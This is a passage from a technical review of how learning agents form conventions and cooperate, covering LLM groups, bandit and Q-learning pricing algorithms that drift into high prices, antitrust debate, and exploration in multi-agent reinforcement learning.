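Pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of copies of the same model, but more often than pairs of people. Similarly, in Hanabi, agents from separate training runs agree less often than copies of the same agent.

The players answered without communicating, so the result measures their existing tendencies and their reasoning about the other player, not a convention learned by trial and error. It does isolate the effect of randomness. If a model gives its favourite answer 85% of the time and scatters the rest, two copies agree about 72% of the time. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's text more random, lowered agreement in every condition, so it helped models that had to differ and hurt models that had to match. Even at extreme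 temperatures, the models remained better than people at matching and worse at differing. They differed more successfully when told to list many valid answers and choose one at random.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of models that interact repeatedly. The groups settled on shared conventions with no central control. They also showed strong collective biases towards some conventions, even when individual agents had no such bias. This can happen if agents choose evenly between two names at first but give up one of them slightly more readily after a mismatch. Testing one agent alone may therefore not reveal which convention a group will adopt.

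Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority, whose members always use an alternative convention, can impose it on the rest of the group. How large the minority must be depends on how the others learn, which a calculation with Shoham and Tennenholtz's rule illustrates. Suppose that a fraction c of a large group is committed to a new action, and that everyone else copies the majority of its last k partners. If a share x of the group now uses the new action, the share later becomes

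c + (1 − c) × (probability that most of k random partners use it).

When agents remember three meetings, a minority of 20% raises the share using its convention to 28%, then 36%, then 43%, and eventually converts everyone. When they remember nine, the share stalls at about 23%. To convert the whole group, the minority must exceed about 11% of it with a memory of three meetings and 22% with a memory of nine. Agents with short memories are therefore easier to move out of a convention, whether good or bad.

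## Confidence-bound learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike in the stag hunt, a player gains by defecting even when the other player cooperates. With the payoffs used earlier (β = 0.6 each at the high price H, γ = 0.3 each at the low price L, and 1 for a seller who undercuts alone while the rival gets 0), L earns more whatever the rival does. Yet two sellers who both use UCB1 end up charging the high price in all but a small and shrinking share of rounds.

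Douglas and colleagues explain how this happens to independent learners, which track the average profit from each price and have no information that a rival exists. They say two such learners collude if, from some round onward, both have a higher average for H than for L. They call this collusion "naive" because neither program can make an agreement or punish a rival for undercutting.

### Two copies of one deterministic rule

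The proof for two copies of a deterministic rule has four steps.

1. Before the first round, both records are empty and therefore identical.
2. A deterministic rule turns identical records into identical choices, so both learners play H or both play L.
3. Both then receive the same payoff, β or γ. Their records are still identical, so step 2 applies to the next round and to every round after it.
4. Neither learner ever plays against a partner who chose differently. Each learner's average for H is therefore exactly β and its average for L exactly γ, so once it has tried both actions it rates H higher for good.

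The argument covers any deterministic rule that tries each action at least once, including explore-then-commit when it tries the arms in turn, and it does not use the confidence bound. The payoffs of 1 and 0 never occur, so the learners compare β with γ and never find out what undercutting would earn. Their data look like data from an ordinary bandit with two arms worth 0.6 and 0.3, where H is the right choice. In the first 10,000 rounds, UCB1 tries L about 160 times, and both sellers earn only 0.3 each time because they cut their prices together.

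The same lockstep makes identical learners collide on radio channels, but it helps them in the Prisoner's Dilemma because both earn more by matching on H than on L.

### When the first moves differ

In the first round neither action has a record, so a UCB rule has to break a tie. If each seller tosses a coin, they start on different prices half the time. Suppose seller 1 plays H and seller 2 plays L, and each then tries its other action. Both have now recorded 0 for H and 1 for L. Though H now looks worthless to both, they act alike from round 3 onward, as the UCB stag hunters who started out of step did.

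Whether they recover depends on the size of the bonus. Douglas and colleagues use a version of UCB with the bonus √(2 ln(1/δ) / n), where n is the number of times the learner has played the action and δ is a fixed confidence parameter. (A smaller δ means a larger bonus.) While the sellers keep playing L together, its score falls towards γ. The score of H stays at √(2 ln(1/δ)), because H has an average of 0 from one trial. The sellers are therefore certain to try H again if √(2 ln(1/δ)) > γ, which is the same as

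δ < e^(−γ²/2).

With γ = 0.3 this means δ < 0.956, which any ordinary setting meets. Douglas and colleagues show that the same condition is enough to keep the sellers returning to H until its average exceeds L's. With δ = 0.1, for example, the sellers try H together in rounds 5, 6 and 8. After round 9, H has an average of 0.45 and L one of 0.44. From then on, each joint trial of H raises H's average towards 0.6 and each joint trial of L lowers L's average towards 0.3, so H's average stays higher.

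Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, had already proved the corresponding result for two UCB1 sellers with two prices. UCB1 needs no condition on δ because its bonus grows with the number of rounds, which eventually brings the sellers back to H wherever they start.

### Synchronicity

Learners that do not always play the same action as each other can still end up rating H higher than L. To work out when this happens, Douglas and colleagues define the synchronicity of an action as the share of the rounds in which a learner played it that the other learner played it too. ξ_H and ξ_L denote the synchronicity of H and L.

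H pays β when the other learner matches it and 0 otherwise, so its average is β × ξ_H. L pays γ when matched and 1 otherwise, so its average is γ × ξ_L + (1 − ξ_L), or 1 − (1 − γ) × ξ_L. The learner rates H higher when the first average exceeds the second, that is, when

β × ξ_H + (1 − γ) × ξ_L > 1.

Two copies of a deterministic rule that start in the same state have a synchronicity of 1 for both actions. The left side is then β + 1 − γ, which exceeds 1 in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Two learners that choose actions by coin toss have a synchronicity of about one half for each action, so the left side is about (1 + β − γ)/2, which is always below 1.

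Counting the rounds in which the learners match is not enough to answer the question. Douglas and colleagues compare two 12-round histories in a game with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, and the learners match in ten rounds of each.

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Both play H | 10 | 5 |
| Only learner 1 plays H | 1 | 1 |
| Only learner 2 plays H | 1 | 1 |
| Both play L | 0 | 5 |
| ξ_H | 10/11 | 5/6 |
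| ξ_L | 0 | 5/6 |
| Average for H | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Average for L | 1 | 0.375 |
| Better-looking action | L | H |

In the first history, both learners cooperate in ten of the first twelve rounds, but L looks far better to each because each played it only once, when the other played H. In the second history, five rounds of joint defection have pulled down the average for L. Learners thus need to defect together often enough to learn that joint defection yields a low payoff.

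Since β and 1 − γ are both below 1, the condition can hold only if ξ_H + ξ_L is greater than 1, meaning that the partner plays H more often when the learner plays H than when the learner plays L. Douglas and colleagues prove that if the two learners' moves are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, both rate L higher than H for any values of β and γ.

### Learners that explore at random

Under constant epsilon-greedy, the two learners explore independently, and this always leads to defection in the long run. With ε = 0.1, each learner plays its less-favoured action in 5% of rounds. If the partner currently prefers H, the learner's average payoff for H tends to 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 and its average for L to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 0.97. If the partner prefers L, the averages tend to 0.03 for H and about 0.34 for L. L has the higher average in both cases, so any spell of cooperation ends and both learners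 settle on L, apart from the occasional random H.

Douglas and colleagues extend this result to all persistently random rules whose choice probabilities settle over time. The result can fail if the probabilities don't settle. Suppose both learners play H with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd ones. Each draws its own random numbers and always gives both actions some probability, but they tend to play H in the same rounds because both follow the round number. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the average payoff is then about 0.74 for H and 0.57 for L, so both learners rate H higher.

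A learner that explores at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits can end up cooperating by luck. Its averages have to come from a run of coin tosses in which the two learners happened to match unusually often. Douglas and colleagues prove that the chance of this falls exponentially in the number of exploration rounds n, and derive the approximation

probability ≈ e^(−Cn), with C = (1 − β + γ)² / (2[β² + (1 − γ)²] + (1 + β − γ)²).

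For β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, C is 0.16/5.12 ≈ 0.031, which gives a probability of about 4% after 100 rounds and 0.2% after 200. The formula gives the right rate of decline but overstates the probability itself. With these payoffs, ξ_H + ξ_L has to exceed 1.25. Over 100 rounds of coin tosses, the sum has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the chance of exceeding 1.25 is roughly 0.6%.

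Douglas and colleagues make exploration fade slowly by setting ε to η^t in round t, with η just below 1, so the learners begin by choosing at random and gradually stop. While their choices are still mostly random, both find L better. They then play L together more and more often, which pulls its average down towards γ. They play H only when exploring, mostly early on, and over the whole run the partner matches about a quarter of these H moves, so the average for H stays near β/4. If β/4 is greater than γ, the average for L eventually drops below that for H, and both switch to H when almost no exploration is left to disturb them.

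With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, H averages about 0.23 and L falls towards 0.1, so the learners end up cooperating. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, H averages only 0.15 and they keep defecting. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, with 30 runs for each pair of payoffs, the boundary between the two outcomes was close to γ = β/4. The boundary was sharper when exploration faded slowly, because each learner makes about 500 exploratory H moves before exploration stops at η = 0.999 but only about 50 at η = 0.99, where chance has more effect. More exploration therefore eliminates cooperation between explore-then-commit learners, but fading epsilon-greedy learners still cooperate when β is more than about four times γ.

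Constant epsilon-greedy is the safe choice for anyone who wants prices to stay low. But a seller has a reason to avoid it, because the learning rules with the best regret guarantees on a fixed bandit are among those that can end at the high price.

### Unequal learners

Two firms rarely run the same program with the same settings from the same day. Douglas and colleagues could not mathematically analyse learners with different settings, so they simulated 73,000 games of 10,000 rounds, drawing the payoffs and each learner's δ at random. The learners colluded in 41.3% of the games. Each game is deterministic once its settings are fixed, so this figure is the share of sampled settings that led to collusion. Small changes in δ or the payoffs could switch the outcome, with no clear pattern.

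In another 71,000 games, one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other and, while alone in the market, earned 2β at the high price and 2γ at the low one. The sellers colluded in 37.7% of the games, and the length of the head start made little difference (39% for the shortest, 36% for the longest). The proof's guarantee of collusion therefore depends on exact symmetry, but sellers often collude without it.

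Mixing different kinds of algorithm has a much stronger effect. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, simulated pairs of sellers that chose among 21 prices for 250,000 rounds, in five markets with different demand and costs. They tested a version of UCB, epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and Exp3, which chooses at random with odds that rise exponentially with an action's estimated past rewards. Among these four, prices stayed well above the competitive level only when UCB played against UCB. They ended slightly above it when UCB played against epsilon-greedy, and close to it in every other pairing. In separate tests, two Q-learning sellers also reached high prices in some cases.

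Outcomes varied widely from run to run even between two UCB sellers, and the effect shrank considerably with more than three. Bichler and colleagues conclude that fears of widespread algorithmic collusion may be exaggerated. Their results are compatible with those of Douglas and colleagues, who varied UCB's settings but never paired it with another rule.

Bichler and colleagues also prove that a class of "mean-based" rules reaches prices at or next to the competitive equilibrium in markets with identical sellers, under two standard models of demand. UCB averages an action's payoffs over the rounds in which the learner played it. A mean-based rule instead uses the average each action would have earned over all past rounds, given what the rivals did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, L always has the higher average by this measure, so a mean-based learner abandons H, however closely its rival's moves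 match its own. Some versions of Exp3 are mean-based even though they observe only their own payoffs, because they choose at random and correct each payoff for the probability of the action that produced it.

### Noisy rewards

In all the games so far, the same pair of prices always gave the same profits. Real sales fluctuate, and random rewards stop two identical UCB learners from always choosing the same price at the same time, as they can in the stag hunt. Once both have learned that L is profitable, each still tries H now and then, but no longer at the same time, so its average for H falls towards the profit of an undercut seller. Independent UCB learners failed in the climbing game for the same reason.

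Hansen and colleagues measured how much noise this takes. Two sellers used a variant of UCB to choose among 91 prices, from $0.10 to $1.00, for two million rounds. The competitive price was $0.40 and the price that maximised joint profit was $0.80. The table gives the median price over the last 1,000 rounds of 500 runs. A higher signal-to-noise ratio means profits fluctuate less.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price |
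|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.47 |
| 0.2 | $0.45 |
| 0.4 | $0.48 |
| 1 | $0.64 |
| 2.5 | $0.70 |
| 5 | $0.74 |
| 10 | $0.75 |

The two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 69% of runs in the least noisy markets, but in only 3% in the noisiest. Two further tests support the idea that correlation between the sellers raises prices. At every level of noise, prices stayed competitive when both sellers used epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.01, and reached the joint-profit price when one seller used UCB and the other immediately copied its price.

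Douglas and colleagues found a similar pattern in a market with 100 prices. Without noise, UCB sellers learned to charge the highest price allowed, but with noise they generally charged less than explore-then-commit sellers. The theorem about deterministic rules thus describes the case without noise. Moderate noise weakens the effect, and heavy noise removes nearly all of it.

Hansen and colleagues also looked for the pattern in price records for 830 products on Amazon. For the quarter of products with the steadiest demand, the two leading sellers charged more relative to other sellers than they did for the remaining products, and their prices tended to move together more closely. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because Hansen and colleagues estimated the steadiness of demand from the rate of new customer reviews and knew neither the sellers' costs nor whether any of them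 used UCB.

### Play against a deviator

A seller who understands the game can exploit a UCB learner. Suppose two UCB1 sellers with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3 have been in lockstep for 1,000 rounds, and one then switches permanently to L. The other has already charged H about 920 times, so its average payoff from H falls slowly. Over the next 740 rounds, it still charges H about 460 times. The deviator earns about 0.74 per round in this period and the UCB1 seller about 0.11.

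A deviator that always plays L eventually loses its advantage, because the UCB1 seller gradually moves to L as well. After about 2,700 rounds, the deviator's average since the switch has dropped to 0.54, below the payoff from cooperation. A deviator that knows the rule can do better, because it can predict every move of a deterministic learner. It can play L whenever the learner does, so that the learner never gets more than 0.3 from L, and undercut the learner in 40% of the rounds in which the learner plays H. The learner then averages 0.36 from H, still more than it gets from L. In the long run, the deviator earns about 0.76 per round and the learner about 0.36, and the learner cannot detect that it is being exploited.

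Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, studied whether firms would choose such learners if they could foresee how they would perform. They trained pairs of pricing programs together, sorted the programs by how well each cooperated with its training partner and how well it withstood an opponent playing the best reply, and then matched programs that had not trained together. They treated the firms' choice as a "meta-game" in which each firm picked a type of trained program and how fast it would continue learning.

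Unlike the sellers described above, the UCB programs in this study took the previous round's prices into account. Most of them colluded with their training partners, but a best-replying opponent could often exploit them. Firms choosing among UCB programs colluded more than firms choosing among Q-learning programs. However, a Q-learner that started from random estimates was a best reply to most of the UCB options, so a firm free to pick any program would have reason not to use UCB. When both firms had the same costs and chose only among UCB programs, at least one equilibrium had prices above the competitive level.

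### Sellers who stop exploring too soon

Sellers can fail to learn that undercutting is profitable even when they don't move in lockstep. Much of the research on pricing uses Q-learning, and in its best-known simulations (Calvano et al., 2020), two Q-learners took about 1.5 million rounds to settle on high prices. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove that Q-learners can settle on high prices through an incomplete search. Firms in their model choose prices by softmax for a limited time, then always charge the price with the highest estimate.

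Suppose every estimate starts at zero and all firms happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase. That price then has a positive estimate while the others are still at zero, so the firms keep charging it permanently. Chica and colleagues calculate a minimum probability for this path, which proves that the outcome can occur but gives little indication of how common it is. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so the price the firms settle on depends on the path their exploration takes.

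Other sellers do not average the profit from each price separately. They fit a demand curve to their past prices and sales, and charge the price that would be best if the curve were right. A seller who leaves the rivals' prices out of this curve may overestimate how many customers stay when it raises its price. Take two sellers, each of whom sells

2.5 − (own price) + 0.4 × (rival's price).

If the rival's price varies independently of the seller's own, the seller correctly learns that raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by 1 unit. When both sellers then choose their best price, they reach the competitive price of about 1.56. But if the two prices always move together, raising the price by 1 appears to reduce sales by only 0.6 units, because the rival's increase sends some customers back. The fitted demand curve becomes 2.5 − 0.6 × price, and the best price is 2.5/1.2 ≈ 2.08, which is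 the price that maximises the two sellers' joint profit.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, analyse sellers of this kind who explore by adding a random amount to each price. If these random changes stay large enough forever, prices converge to the competitive level. If they fade, as they would for a well-run monopolist, prices can settle at any of a range of levels. In three simulations of this market with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the joint-profit price and one in between.

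*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that such outcomes can arise without a contrived start. The firms first set random prices independently, then set prices using the fitted curve, which they update every round. If all firms begin with similar average prices on the same side of the competitive price, their later prices move in the same direction. This correlation, which was absent during exploration, pushes prices higher. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible starting points guarantee high prices. In the limit of small random variation and a very long run, firms that explore around the same price below the competitive price end up at the monopoly price.

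This seems to contradict the finding that explore-then-commit learners rarely cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but those learners choose one action and never revise it, whereas the firms in Baek and colleagues' model keep estimating from data distorted by their own joint price movements. Simulations based on apartment rents in Greater Boston, with different products and more realistic demand, also produced high prices, especially when firms had experimented with similar prices.

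A seller can avoid the error by including its rivals' prices in its curve. Wu and Zeevi prove that a seller who does so earns more than one who doesn't, and that modelling rivals is each seller's best choice whatever the others do. When all sellers do it, prices become competitive. Firms therefore can't reliably keep prices up by ignoring rivals, unless they lack the data or do not realise what they are missing.

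### Cooperation, convention or mistake

Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so two UCB learners at the high price do not have a convention, even in the loosest sense. Each keeps the high price only because it has never undercut while the other held its price. Chica and colleagues connect their Q-learners to the self-confirming equilibrium, in which players' beliefs are correct about what happens but may be false about what would happen if they acted differently. The lockstep sellers also fit this description. Their averages of 0.6 and 0.3 are correct for the outcomes they meet, but wrong as a guide to what a seller would earn by undercutting alone.

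By the same standard, this is not genuine collusion either. Joseph Harrington, an economist who studies cartels, defines collusion as a scheme that rewards firms for keeping prices high and punishes them for price cuts. Calvano and colleagues later called high prices without such a scheme "spurious" collusion. Chica and colleagues prove that always charging the high price, whatever rivals do, is an equilibrium only if that price is already an equilibrium in a single round. High prices can become an equilibrium if firms permanently punish undercutting, as in Skyrms's repeated game.

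The other reading starts from the results, in which both sellers earn twice as much as they would at the low price and neither program will ever change course on its own. An observer who saw only the prices could not distinguish this from an agreement. Bichler and colleagues accordingly count any lasting price above the competitive level as algorithmic collusion if learning algorithms produced it without being designed to. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues question the usual view that prices stay high only if sellers threaten one another or one of them fails to maximise its profit. Baek and colleagues summarise the result as showing that prices above the competitive level arise when one firm commits to any no-regret algorithm and the other comes close to the best response to it.

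On either reading, the high price depends on how the sellers learned. A seller that tried L on its own a few times would start to abandon H.

Courts face a similar disagreement. In the United States, proving that firms broke antitrust law often requires evidence that they meant to coordinate. Douglas and colleagues point out that their learners provide no such evidence, because each acts only on its own data. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that shared intent should not be necessary, and that high prices produced by algorithms count as a tacit agreement if they rest on an inefficient mechanism that a court could practicably remedy.

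The right remedy depends on how the high prices arise. Some economists have proposed banning programs that react to competitors' prices. Such a ban would not affect the learners of Douglas and colleagues, which don't observe those prices, and it would prevent sellers from using the fuller demand curves that lower prices in Wu and Zeevi's model. Douglas and colleagues point instead to firms in one market that buy the same learning program from one supplier. Those firms could end up with high prices even if the supplier never intended it.

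"Cooperation" here means only cooperation between the sellers, since the payoff table leaves out customers. In the market that Hansen and colleagues simulated, the joint-profit price is $0.80, twice the competitive price of $0.40. When both sellers move to the higher price, some customers stop buying, and each seller's sales fall by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24 units per round. Each seller's profit still rises by a third, from 0.144 to 0.192.

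Evidence of such harm outside simulations is limited. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose by 28% after both adopted pricing software, while prices did not change at stations without a local competitor. This suggests that the software weakened competition rather than simply helping each station to price better. But the figure does not show which learning rule the software used, or whether the stations' programs changed prices in step, learned to punish price cuts or never learned that undercutting would be profitable.

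## Exploration and cooperation among agents that react to each other

The UCB sellers saw only their own profits and kept prices high because neither found out what it would earn by undercutting the other. If agents can see what others did, or if their actions change the environment, an agent that defects now may get less reward later. Cooperation can then be in each agent's own interest, even after the agent learns how much reward defection brings. Exploration may help such a group escape mutual defection, but it may also disrupt the behaviour that makes cooperation worthwhile. Studies published in 2026 report effects in both directions.

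### Agents that remember one round

Several of these studies use the donation game, a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c and the partner gains b. With b = 5 and c = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives 0, a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Two agents that play repeatedly and remember both moves from the last round can follow a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift", which is to cooperate if those moves were the same and defect if they differed.

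If one of two agents following this rule defects once, it earns 5 instead of 4. Their moves differed, so both defect in the next round, earning 0 instead of 4, and then cooperate again. The defector gains 1 now and loses 4 a round later, so defecting lowers its discounted return if the discount factor δ is above 1/4. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* proves the general condition, δ > c/(b − c), for this rule to be stable among epsilon-greedy Q-learners.

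Two better-known rules do worse. Grim trigger needs only δ > c/b, but it responds to any defection by defecting forever, so a single exploratory defection ends cooperation permanently. The paper finds that grim trigger becomes unstable when agents are patient and explore little. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is never stable, because a patient agent facing it does better by always cooperating and an impatient one does better by always defecting.

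Cooperation can be the right choice in this game for agents with memory. Epsilon-greedy Q-learners without memory can also cooperate if they start with optimistic estimates, but only because they explore too little to value defection correctly. The paper shows that this mistaken cooperation disappears when ε exceeds 1 − √(c/b), or about 0.55 with these payoffs.

### From defection to win-stay, lose-shift

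Learners may never reach a cooperative rule, even if it is stable. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that two agents sharing one table of Q-values can reach such a rule from constant defection, even with no exploration, if the initial values are optimistic enough.

In one example, two agents play the donation game with δ = 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.1. After mutual defection, the table's starting values are 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. After mutual cooperation, they are 5 for cooperating and 6 for defecting. Defecting also has the higher value after one agent cooperates and the other defects. Both agents have just defected.

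1. In rounds 1 to 10 both agents defect and earn 0. The value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 3 to just below 2, the value of cooperating.
2. In rounds 11 to 16 they cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 6 to 4.9, below the 5 for cooperating.
3. From round 17 on they always cooperate, and the value of doing so rises towards 4/(1 − 0.6) = 10.

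The initial values have to lie within certain limits. For instance, if the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation had started at 3, the value of defecting there would never have fallen below it, and the agents would have alternated forever. The agents also never experience a mismatch, so their readiness to punish one comes entirely from the initial values.

Bertrand and colleagues prove that when the exploration and learning rates are small, the agents move with high probability from constant defection to either the alternating pattern or win-stay, lose-shift. In their simulations, cooperation was most likely when both rates were low, and it never appeared at ε = 0.2. Win-stay, lose-shift is worthwhile only if the partner's next move depends on the agent's current move, and random moves weaken that dependence. Deep Q-networks first trained against a random opponent also moved from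 defection to win-stay, lose-shift.

The proofs depend on the shared table. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which learners with separate tables switched between several rules but mostly played win-stay, lose-shift. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe similar results for pairs of Q-learners, which cooperated most when they learned slowly and valued future rewards highly.

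### Preferences that fade

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, work out what permanent exploration does in Markov games. Each of their agents estimates the value of every action in every state and shifts probability towards the better ones. It maximises

(average value of its actions) + η × entropy,

where entropy, −Σ p ln p, is highest when all actions are equally likely, and η sets the strength of exploration.

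With two actions, let z = ln(probability of cooperating / probability of defecting). If the value estimates adjust much faster than behaviour does, z follows

dz/dt = D(z) − ηz,

where D is the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting, given how everyone currently behaves. As in smooth Q-learning, the first term favours the better action and the second pulls the agent back towards random choice. If D stayed constant, the solution would be

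z(t) = e^(−ηt) z(0) + (1 − e^(−ηt)) D/η.

After a time of 1/η, 37% of the initial preference is left. Old advantages therefore fade, and an agent keeps a strong preference only while the preferred action remains better. When z stops changing, it equals D/η, which is the softmax equilibrium at temperature η. If η = 0, z instead adds up every advantage the agent has seen.

Geng and colleagues prove that without exploration the agents cannot converge to an equilibrium in which they randomise. In the z coordinates, learning may stretch a set of starting policies in one direction and squeeze it in another, but a weighted measure of the set's volume never changes, so the set cannot shrink to a point. Exploration shrinks this volume at a rate of η per coordinate. An equilibrium is then stable exactly when η exceeds the fastest rate at which feedback from the values would amplify a small deviation.

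They illustrate this with Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Their version has two states, and the players' roles are reversed in the second. At a discount factor of 0.95, learning without exploration was chaotic. With η = 0.1, all ten starting points they tried led to the equilibrium in which both players toss fair coins.

### A dilemma in which defection damages the environment

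In the second game, agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 while the environment is in a good state. Any defection moves it to a bad state, where both agents earn 0 whatever they do. The environment recovers with probability 0.05 per round, or after 20 rounds on average. The discount factor is 0.9.

A defector saves the cost of 1 but ruins the environment. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability x in the good state. Working out the long-run values of the two states gives

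D = −1 + 2.48x² / (0.72 − 0.62x²).

If the partner never cooperates, D is −1, because the environment will deteriorate whatever the agent does. D reaches 0 at x ≈ 0.48 and about 24 at x = 1. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation are therefore both self-sustaining without exploration.

With exploration, a preference for defecting cannot settle at anything stronger than −1/η. At η = 1.5 this limit is −0.67, so even agents that almost always defect come to cooperate 34% of the time. At that rate, the advantage of defecting has shrunk to D = −0.56, which weakens the preference to −0.37 and raises cooperation to 41%. The probability of cooperating, x, keeps rising past 0.48, where cooperating becomes the better action. At η = 0.5 the limit is −2, and cooperation stops rising at 13%.

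Solving D = ηz gives the stable outcomes at the four exploration strengths that Geng and colleagues examined:

| η | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or nearly 100% |
| 1.5 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 52% or nearly 100% |
| 5.5 | 51% |

Geng and colleagues found that about half of all starting points led to cooperation at η = 0.5, and that all of them did when exploration was stronger, at η = 1.5. But stronger exploration also weakens the preference for cooperating. At η = 5.5 the agents choose almost at random, both cooperate in only about a quarter of the rounds in the good state, and the environment is in the bad state about 94% of the time.

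The benefit depends on how much the agents value the future. With a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the same calculation gives a stable outcome with less than 50% cooperation at every level of η, so no amount of exploration rules it out. The calculation also assumes that agents always know the true values of both actions, so exploration changes how they act on their estimates but not how accurate those estimates are.

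### Nine hundred agents, one network

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite effect in a larger system of 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0. A lone defector gets 1 + h and a lone cooperator gets −h. Weng and Lee vary h, the harshness of the game, from 0.1 to 0.4. Each agent sees its own last move and those of its neighbours.

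All 900 agents share one deep Q-network, trained on their pooled experience. They choose actions by softmax at a temperature that falls steadily over 95,000 rounds. Weng and Lee then stop the learning and measure cooperation for another 5,000 rounds.

The more the agents had explored in training, the less they cooperated afterwards, and the effect was stronger in harsher games. The result for each setting was an average of 30 runs. Cooperation also fell with more exploration on grids of up to 2,500 agents and with different network sizes, discount factors and training methods.

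The evidence that exploration was off during the test is weaker than it appears. The main tests used a temperature of 0.1. Cooperation fell in the same way in a further test that Weng and Lee describe as greedy, but they report its temperature as 1, and softmax is far from greedy at that temperature. Temperature matters here because the gap between the two actions' values shrank towards zero as training exploration increased. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent with a gap of 0.1 picks the better action 73% of the time, and one with no gap picks either action with equal probability. Part of the measured decline in cooperation could therefore come from agents that no longer had a clear preference.

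Weng and Lee argue that one network cannot serve so many agents while all of them are exploring. The average size of the values remained stable, so training did not break down. But inside the network, situations in which agents cooperated became harder to distinguish from those in which they defected. The same five moves can also mean different things at different times. Four cooperating neighbours may be a lasting cluster at one stage of training and an accident of exploration at another, and the network cannot distinguish the two. Weng and Lee tested this explanation with two changes.

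To compare ten networks with one, Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. For each level of exploration, they recorded the harshest game in which cooperation stayed above a set threshold. With one network, this limit fell steadily as exploration increased, but with ten it fell at first and then partly recovered. Splitting the network made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but the grouped agents cooperated much less overall, so Weng and Lee had to set the threshold at 15% for them and 55% for the single network.

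**Signals about training.** They added the current temperature, an indicator of training progress, or both to what each agent sees. The temperature alone helped a little at low exploration and hurt at high exploration. The progress indicator alone helped a lot, but only in a narrow middle range. With both signals, cooperation rose slightly as exploration increased, instead of falling. This supports the idea that agents need to know how far training has advanced. But the temperature follows a fixed schedule, so within one run it already reveals the stage of training, and it is unclear why the agents needed both signals.

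### Who explores, and what they try

The agents in these studies all explore at the same rate. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, let the rate depend on reputation. Their 40,000 Q-learners on a grid each have their own table and remember only their own last move. An agent gains reputation by cooperating and loses it by defecting, on a scale from 0 to 100, and its exploration rate is

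ε₀^(1 + tanh(k × (own reputation − neighbours' average) / 100)).

With ε₀ = 0.02 and k = 1, an agent whose reputation is 50 points below its neighbours' explores 12% of the time, and one whose reputation is 50 points above explores 0.3% of the time. Cooperation rose when k was positive and fell when it was negative. A negative k also produces both high and low exploration rates, but it gives the high rates to agents with good reputations, so the difference in cooperation comes mainly from which agents explore. An agent that mostly defects can recover its reputation by trying cooperation, while a random defection by a cooperator damages its own reputation and lowers its neighbours' rewards.

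In most of Li and colleagues' simulations, reputation also counts directly towards an agent's reward, which by itself makes cooperation more attractive. When they removed that term, the effect of k had the same direction. With k at 1, cooperation rose slightly as they raised the baseline rate ε₀, dropped markedly at intermediate rates, and approached 50% as the agents' choices became random.

In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) let agents explore strategies for communicating as well as cooperating. Before each donation game, a player can send a free signal that it intends to cooperate. Each of the eight strategies specifies whether to signal, how to respond to a signal and how to respond to silence. Instead of using reinforcement learning, the 2,500 agents usually copy neighbours who earn more, and with a small probability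 μ they adopt a random strategy.

On grids, random networks and small-world networks (mostly local links with a few long-range ones), cooperation was highest when μ was about 0.001. At 0.00001, a population that started out defecting kept defecting. At 0.001, agents that cooperate only with signallers occasionally appear and form clusters that keep defectors out. Unconditional cooperators then spread inside the clusters, followed by silent agents that exploit them. Defection returns until the cycle starts again. At 0.01 and above, random changes break up the clusters before they can grow.

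The benefit disappeared when the temptation to defect was strong or when conditional strategies were costly to use. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, cooperation was nearly complete without exploration, and exploration only reduced it.

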